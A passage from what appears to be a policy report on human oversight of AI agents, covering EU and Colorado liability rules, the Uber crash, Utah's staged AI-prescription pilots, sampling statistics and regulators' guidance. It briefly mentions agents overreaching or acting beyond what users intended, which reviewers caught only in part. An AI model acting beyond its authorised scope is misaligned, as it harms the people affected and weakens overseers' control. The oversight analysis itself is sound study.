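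Oversight duties make it easier to find an employee to dismiss when oversight fails. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people. Colorado requires deployers to designate the individual who conducts a review and to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years. An employer's files may show a recruiter's name beside 390 rejections. If they also show that her manager gave her 50 agents to oversee and that she emailed twice asking for help, an investigator can see what both of them did. The laws clearly lead employers to record who reviewed a decision, but they don't explicitly require records of the workload managers assigned or the reviewer's requests for help.

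#### How Colorado divides fault between companies

Under Colorado's Act, if someone brings a discrimination case over a decision that automated technology materially influenced, the developer and the deployer share responsibility according to their relative fault. Suppose a court awards rejected applicants $500,000 and finds the employer 70% at fault, because it ignored warnings in the documentation, and the developer 30%. On a simple division, the employer would owe $350,000 and the developer $150,000.

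A developer is not liable under this provision for uses it didn't intend, market, document, configure or agree to. An employer whose HR department turns a general office agent into a hiring tool could therefore bear all the fault. The employer can't defend itself by arguing that the software made the decision, or by showing its own compliance with the Act's other requirements.

The Act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor can't use its standard contract to shift the cost of its own faults to a small employer. There is an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the system in a way the developer never intended. Companies may still buy insurance.

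These rules do not divide blame among the people who work for the employer. If a court finds the employer 70% at fault, the Act does not specify how much of that is due to an inattentive recruiter and how much to the manager who set the workload.

#### The EU's new product liability rules

Nannini and colleagues list the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that agent providers must consider. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product causes certain kinds of harm, the manufacturer must compensate the victim even if it was not negligent. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

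A third party's contribution to the harm, such as an overseer's inattention, also doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer therefore has one less reason to blame the overseer, although it may be able to recover some of the money from others afterwards.

The directive does little for people whom an agent treats unfairly. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A tenant injured by a faulty heating agent could claim under it, but an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring agent would have to claim under other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection.

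### The case for naming an overseer

Without a named overseer, there may be nobody responsible. An agent can't pay damages or lose its job, and a company can describe a harmful decision as a technical error. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines can't be. A named person also gives a rejected applicant somebody to question and colleagues somebody to call when the agent misbehaves. At Knight Capital, a person with clear authority to disconnect the faulty trading system could have saved the firm a lot of money.

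The oversight role can also strengthen an employee's position. A recruiter asked to oversee another 20 agents can reply that Article 26 of the AI Act requires her employer to give her the "necessary" support, and that she doesn't have it. This is a stronger argument than saying she is busy, because the employer risks a fine if she is right. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

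US aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over its operation. Elish criticises the rule because it leaves responsibility with the pilot while automation takes over much of the control. But the rule is still better than an arrangement in which an employer makes its overseer responsible without giving them authority.

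The overseer needs authority over how the organisation uses the system, as well as over individual actions. Vasquez could brake at any moment, but a driver in her position couldn't put a second person back in the car or turn the Volvo's safety systems back on. The argument for naming an overseer is convincing if that person can refuse an unsafe arrangement, but much weaker if they can only press a stop button.

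### Protections for overseers

#### Limits on workload

Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a compulsory break after at most four and a half. After the crash, it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The shorter limit would probably not have saved Herzberg, because the car had been on public roads for only 39 minutes and the NTSB ruled out fatigue.

A limit on how much one person must do would have been more useful than shorter shifts. When Uber removed the second crew member, the driver had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the driver to watch television. The equivalent for a fleet of hiring agents is a maximum number of agents or decisions per overseer. Shorter shifts would do little to help a recruiter who has to watch 50 agents at once.

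#### Power to stop without penalty

Vasquez already had the power to stop the car, so this protection would not have changed the last six seconds before the crash. It matters more in offices, where overseers may notice a problem but fear the consequences of acting, or have targets that discourage them from acting, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Protecting people who admit that they can't stay attentive might have helped in Tempe. Uber had told supervisors that tired drivers could go home without being disciplined. It also encouraged drivers to report their own violations, but using a phone at the wheel was grounds for dismissal. Of the 18 drivers it caught, it dismissed nine and retrained the others. Drivers therefore had good reason to hide lapses that could have shown Uber that the job was too monotonous for one person. A company can let staff report boredom safely and still punish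 someone for watching television on duty.

#### Tests of whether overseers notice failures

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. It is simpler to check that documents exist or that software meets an accuracy threshold. Uber's training programme illustrates the difficulty. It lasted at least three weeks, used motorised dummies as pedestrians, and required drivers to pass written and driving tests. Vasquez knew how to respond to a pedestrian but wasn't looking, and the NTSB found that her experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

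Employers therefore need to test overseers during ordinary work. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Earlier in the trip that ended in the crash, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The cameras would have raised an alert then, so they are the protection most likely to have prevented the crash.

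Planted errors would test recruiters much better than watching their eyes, because people can look at an application without understanding it. The employer should decide beforehand how to interpret the results. If one overseer in ten misses most of the planted errors, that person may need training, but if eight do, the job is badly designed and disciplining them would be unfair and useless.

Monitoring can also harm the person it is meant to protect. Uber's old camera did nothing to correct Vasquez before the crash, but its footage later provided evidence against her. An employer that collects data on its overseers but reviews it only after an accident is mainly protecting itself.

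#### Responsibility held by senior managers

Uber had no separate safety division for its self-driving cars. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. After the crash, the company created an independent safety department led by people with more than 20 years' experience in the field.

This protection addresses the decisions that Vasquez didn't make. A senior manager who was personally accountable for safety would have had a reason to question the single-driver crews and the disabled brakes, and investigators would have known whom to ask about them. But Uber had already given somebody the duty, so a title alone would not have prevented the crash. The manager also needs relevant experience and should not have targets that depend on running more cars.

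Knight Capital's chief executive certified controls that later failed, so a signature alone isn't enough. An employer could have a senior manager approve how many agents each overseer monitors, with the latest results of tests using planted errors attached, and keep that approval in the same file as the overseer's name.

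## Oversight designs that regulators have accepted or proposed

Most oversight laws let the company using the AI decide how much human checking to do. But when Utah allowed an AI system to issue acne prescriptions in October 2026, it specified when a physician must check the system's work. The system is much narrower than a general-purpose agent, but prescribing normally requires a professional licence, and in the later stages patients receive prescriptions that no doctor has seen.

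### Acne prescriptions in three stages

The system belongs to Nolla Health, a start-up whose app examines photographs of a patient's face and their answers to questions about their health. It can prescribe only treatments approved in advance, all of them applied to the skin, and doesn't treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages of the pilot, which ends on 5 October 2027.

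| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes to the patient |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week |

The first stage uses prior approval, and the other two use after-the-fact review. The list of permitted treatments sets limits in advance at every stage. The pilot is therefore based at first on the view that a competent person can oversee the software effectively, and it moves towards the view that people should set the limits and software should work within them.

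Utah can do this because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may sign contracts that suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time. The agency that normally enforces the rule must sign too. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) obliges Nolla to follow its safety protocol, which Nolla can change only if all parties sign. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for medical harm. The contract binds only Nolla and states that Utah does not endorse the product.

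But a state can't waive federal law. In the ASCO article, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether the system is a medical device that needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, and whether an AI tool may prescribe at all.

Nolla has a strong commercial reason to reach the later stages. Its subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each case, one review costs $7.50, more than a month's subscription at that price. Reviewing one case in twenty would cost an average of about 38 cents per prescription.

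The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company can propose benchmarks for moving between stages, but the office and the licensing agency must approve them. A system ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it before monitoring becomes lighter, and a system that misses a benchmark doesn't advance.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, a physician would disagree with the treatment of 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage, after those 20 already had their prescriptions. That is probably tolerable for a skin cream, since two clinicians might also disagree about acne and a patient can stop using the cream, but it would be much less tolerable for a blood thinner.

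Automation bias also makes physicians' agreement with the system an imperfect benchmark, unless they choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice in at least some cases.

### The earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with a company called Doctronic, includes blood thinners. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets the company's AI renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

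To renew a prescription, the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system compares the photo with an electronic record of the patient's prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If something conflicts or looks risky, it passes the case to a physician.

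The original agreement required physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals before they went to the pharmacy, the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they went, and then 5–10% of all renewals each month. A language model also reviews every conversation with a patient.

Pharmacists provide a further check. The system labels its renewals as AI-generated, and a pharmacist who doubts one can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Pharmacists see every prescription before the patient gets the medicine and have no obvious stake in the pilot's success, though they don't repeat the whole assessment. The hypothetical hiring agent has no equivalent check, because nobody outside the employer handles a rejection before the applicant reads it.

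Legion Health runs a similar pilot for psychiatric medicines. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a clinician must review the first 250 requests in advance. The system must hand over a case if there are signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or worsening symptoms, among other things. Urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. That is a long time for someone with suicidal thoughts, so the pilot can't replace emergency care.

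#### How Utah tightened the first stage

Doctronic's agreement lists three measures for the first stage but sets no pass mark for any of them: how many eligible requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The agreement names more than 170 medicines, so 250 patients would have provided fewer than two cases per medicine on average.

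The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Each advance still needs the office's approval. The state also removed two medicines from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, for headaches.

The new rule is a large improvement. Suppose the system makes a mistake in 2% of prescriptions for one group of medicines, and that group accounts for 10 of the first 250 prescriptions. The chance that those 10 include at least one mistake is about 18%. With 250 prescriptions from the same group, it is over 99%.

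#### Results and objections

About three months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first stage. According to the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, the reported risk to the patient ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside test found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

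These results are reassuring about the AI and the physicians together, but they are weaker evidence about the AI alone, because a clinician had to authorise every request. The disagreements are more informative about the AI because they show what it would have done if nobody had checked.

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the state's AI prescription pilot. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In July the board still wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The state now discusses proposals with a working group of the board before approving them, and says new proposals will also go to outside evaluators.

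The pilots also raise the problem of the moral crumple zone. Every prescription carries a physician's name and licence, but in the last stage the physician will not have seen most of the prescriptions. Utah partly addresses this in its agreement with Doctronic by promising not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. A patient can still sue for malpractice, and the state requires the companies to carry insurance for AI-related claims or cover the cost themselves.

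#### What can stop a Utah pilot

In Utah's pilots, the system must hand a case over to a person if the case meets an agreed trigger or the patient asks. If the system misses a benchmark, it stays at its current stage. The state can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, and it is legally required to audit the companies while their agreements run.

The state says its agreements give a company no incentive to escalate fewer cases. That seems optimistic, because each escalation uses a physician's time. Doctronic must report each month how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The state should therefore be able to spot a sudden fall in escalations, but only if someone there checks the reports for one.

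Doctronic's agreement doesn't set an error rate at which the system must pause. It also doesn't automatically return the system to the first stage when the company changes the underlying model. Both gaps are significant because the design relies on early results to justify lighter checks later.

### What a sample can detect

Whether the last stage is safe depends partly on how much a physician can learn from a sample. If the physician picks cases at random and recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one is:

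chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of cases checked)

If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and the physician checks 50, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore only about 39%.

| Cases checked | 0.1% are wrong | 1% are wrong | 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
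| 250 | 22% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A weekly sample of 50 would reveal a serious fault quickly but could easily miss a rare one for months. At a 1% error rate, the first error would take about two and a half weeks on average to appear in the sample, and patients would be using the wrong medicine in the meantime.

Finding no errors in a sample is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. If a physician checks 100 prescriptions and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 1,000 prescriptions with no errors, that figure falls to about 0.3%. This is a good reason to have a second stage in which physicians review every prescription, even though they can no longer prevent the errors they find.

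Reviewers also miss errors. If the physician recognises only 60% of them, about the share of overreach that Yan's participants blocked when every action needed their approval, the chance of finding at least one error in 50 cases falls from 39% to 26%.

The number of cases reviewed matters much more than the percentage. If Doctronic's system renewed 2,000 prescriptions in a month and 1% were wrong, there would be 20 errors. A 5% sample would be 100 cases and would contain only one of those errors on average. If the system renewed only 200 prescriptions, a 5% sample would be ten cases, and the company would learn almost nothing from it.

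Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens after an error, because without a rule people can explain away each error as it appears. Suppose the rule is to pause the system if a weekly sample of 50 contains two or more errors. A system that is wrong 5% of the time would trigger a pause in 72% of weeks, and one that is wrong 1% of the time would do so in 9% of weeks, or about five times a year. If physicians consider a 1% error rate acceptable, those five pauses are false alarms, and the company will want a looser rule.

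Even with a good rule, sampling does very little for the individual patient, whose case the physician probably never opens.

### Utah's draft definition of meaningful review

Utah officials seem to agree that checking a sample doesn't replace having a person check each case. On 24 November 2026, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a state legislator published draft language for a law on AI in health care. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft would require a licensed clinician to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reached the patient, and would give the clinician authority to change or reject it.

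The draft also lists five practices that don't count as meaningful review. Most of them match oversight designs that companies use or might want to use.

| What would not count | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking only a sample | The third stage of Nolla's pilot |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | The second stage of Nolla's pilot |
| Confirming only that the system ran or a form is complete | A clinician who checks that every box has an entry |
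| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | A one-hour delay during which a clinician may cancel a prescription |
| Review by someone with too many outputs, or too little time or information | One clinician who approves a prescription every eight seconds |

The Utah draft, in the last row, is the most unusual. The EU's AI Act requires "necessary" support for overseers, and Colorado requires reviewers to have enough information, but the Utah draft would make having an overloaded reviewer legally equivalent to having none. It sets no maximum caseload, so a court or regulator would still have to decide how many cases are too many.

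The draft would allow systems that work without meaningful review only under a temporary agreement with the state, like those that Nolla and Doctronic have. This is a sensible answer to the critics' worry about nominal reviewers, because a company running such a system would have to admit that nobody reviews each case and accept audits in return.

Responsibility would depend on who controls the system. Anyone who could configure, direct or disable a system that acts before review would count as a health-care provider and could face a malpractice claim. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of these providers. For systems that only advise, a clinician who relied on a wrong output would have a presumption in their favour if nothing could reasonably have revealed the error. This presumption would not protect the hospital from claims over how it chose or monitored the system.

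Juries would decide what counts as reasonable, and experiments suggest that they could be influenced by whether a reviewer examines a case before seeing the AI's output. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag. Asking reviewers to form their own view first may protect them from liability as well as protect their patients, although mock jurors don't hear a full trial.

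The draft has no bill number yet, and its sponsors are asking for comments before the 2027 legislative session. It may change substantially before a vote.

### Official guidance on agents

Regulators elsewhere have mostly issued guidance, which usually names the points at which people should be involved but leaves the numbers to the company.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* comes closest to an oversight design for agents in general. It sets out four levels of human involvement and advises organisations to choose checkpoints at which an agent must ask for approval. Good candidates are high-stakes or irreversible actions and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. It also recommends limiting the agent's tools and access beforehand and auditing whether the human oversight works. The framework combines the first and third views, and its recommendation to audit oversight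 partly reflects the second. It is voluntary and does not specify how many checkpoints an organisation should have.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh a system's recommendation against other information, to have the authority and competence to reject it, and not to apply it routinely. This reflects the view that a competent person can oversee the system effectively. The approach works best for decisions that a reviewer can reject at a clear point, such as whether to grant a loan. It is harder to apply to an agent whose earlier steps, such as choosing which records to open, have largely settled the result before the reviewer sees it.

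In the US, FINRA suggests that brokers considering AI agents think about where to put a person in the loop, how to track what the agents do, and how to restrict their behaviour. It warns in particular about agents that act without human approval or beyond what the user intended. The suggestions are not binding, but brokers' existing duty to supervise their business is, and it covers work done by agents. A broker that ignored the suggestions would not break a rule on agents, but it might struggle to show that it had supervised them.

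US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk (the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused) in 2026, but the new text reportedly doesn't cover AI agents. Banks can still apply the same practices to agents, such as independent testing before use, but they can't cite the guidance as approval of a particular oversight design.

### Accountability instead of a person in the loop

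Some financial officials doubt that a person in the loop is the right requirement. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that it is more important for firms to retain overall accountability (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

This approach is closest to the view that people can't oversee agents at machine speed, at least for individual decisions. It also fits what happened at Knight Capital, where a working limit would have helped more than another person watching the screen. A firm that must answer for the result has a reason to find out which controls work, and doesn't have to pay for reviewers who catch nothing.

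Accountability works best, though, when somebody notices the harm and can measure it. A bank whose trading agent loses €10 million knows about it the same day. If a lending agent wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may never learn of the mistake, so the bank might not have to answer for it. A firm can also be formally accountable while a junior employee takes the blame. Accountability can't replace a human decision or review where the law gives people a right to one, as the GDPR and Colorado's Act do in some cases.

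The officials' remarks are not binding and don't specify an oversight design. However, they suggest that a bank should expect further questions if it tells its supervisor that a person approves every transaction.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who checks, and when | Share of cases seen | What triggers a stop | Status | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah pilots, first stage | A clinician, before the prescription goes out | All | The clinician refuses, or a benchmark isn't met | Approved, and binding on the company | Competent overseer |
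| Utah pilots, second stage | A physician, afterwards | All at Doctronic, daily reviews at Nolla | A listed danger sign, or the state ends the pilot | Approved, and binding on the company | Competent overseer, with advance limits |
| Utah pilots, last stage | A physician, afterwards | 5–10% a month at Doctronic, a weekly sample at Nolla | The same as in the second stage | Approved, and binding on the company | Advance limits |
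| Utah's draft law | A clinician, before the output reaches the patient | All, except under a state agreement | The clinician rejects the output | Proposal | Competent overseer, with the critics' doubts about overload |
| Singapore's framework | A person, at checkpoints | Whatever reaches a checkpoint | A risky, irreversible or unusual action | Voluntary guidance | Competent overseer and advance limits |
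| UK data protection | A person, before the decision | Every decision that isn't to count as solely automated | The reviewer rejects the recommendation | Binding law, with guidance on its meaning | Competent overseer |
| FINRA on agents | The broker chooses | The broker chooses | Limits that the broker sets | Guidance, on top of binding supervision rules | Advance limits, with some human approval |
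| Bank of England and Financial Stability Board officials | The firm answers for the result | Not specified | Not specified | Remarks | People can't keep up |

Only Utah's agreements specify how many cases a person must see, and they cover a few companies for a year at a time. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading are binding and at least as precise, but they set limits and alerts rather than the share of orders that a person reads.

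Regulators seem most willing to accept light human checking when the task is narrow and mistakes are easy to correct. Utah's office says it is less willing to test a system the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm is to undo. Mistakes with acne cream tend to be minor and easy to correct. Doctronic's list is a harder case because it includes heart medicines, and a wrong renewal of one can do serious damage before the monthly sample is checked.

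### Utah's stages applied to a hiring agent

An employer could copy the staged approach without waiting for a regulator. A recruiter would approve the first 250 rejections for each type of job, review the next 1,000 within a day of their being sent, and then check a random 5% of the rest. At one minute per application, the first stage would take a little over four hours and the second almost 17.

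Separate counts for each type of job matter for the same reason as Utah's separate counts for each group of medicines. Without them, a single vacancy with 390 rejections would complete the first stage, and good results with accountants are weak evidence of how well the agent assesses a nurse's career. The employer should also return to the first stage whenever the provider replaces the underlying model, although Doctronic's agreement has no such requirement.

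Suppose the agent later rejects 4,800 applicants in a month and 5% of the rejections, or 240, are mistakes. The recruiter would spend four hours checking a sample of 240 rejections and find about 12 mistakes, which is plenty to show that something is wrong. If the employer has agreed beforehand to go back to prior approval at, say, five mistakes, the sample will protect next month's applicants. The employer would have to reopen the unsampled rejections to help the other 228 people who were wrongly rejected.

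In the EU, rejections in the second and third stages would be solely automated decisions under the GDPR, even if a recruiter reads the file the next morning. To move past the first stage, the employer would need one of the law's three exceptions.
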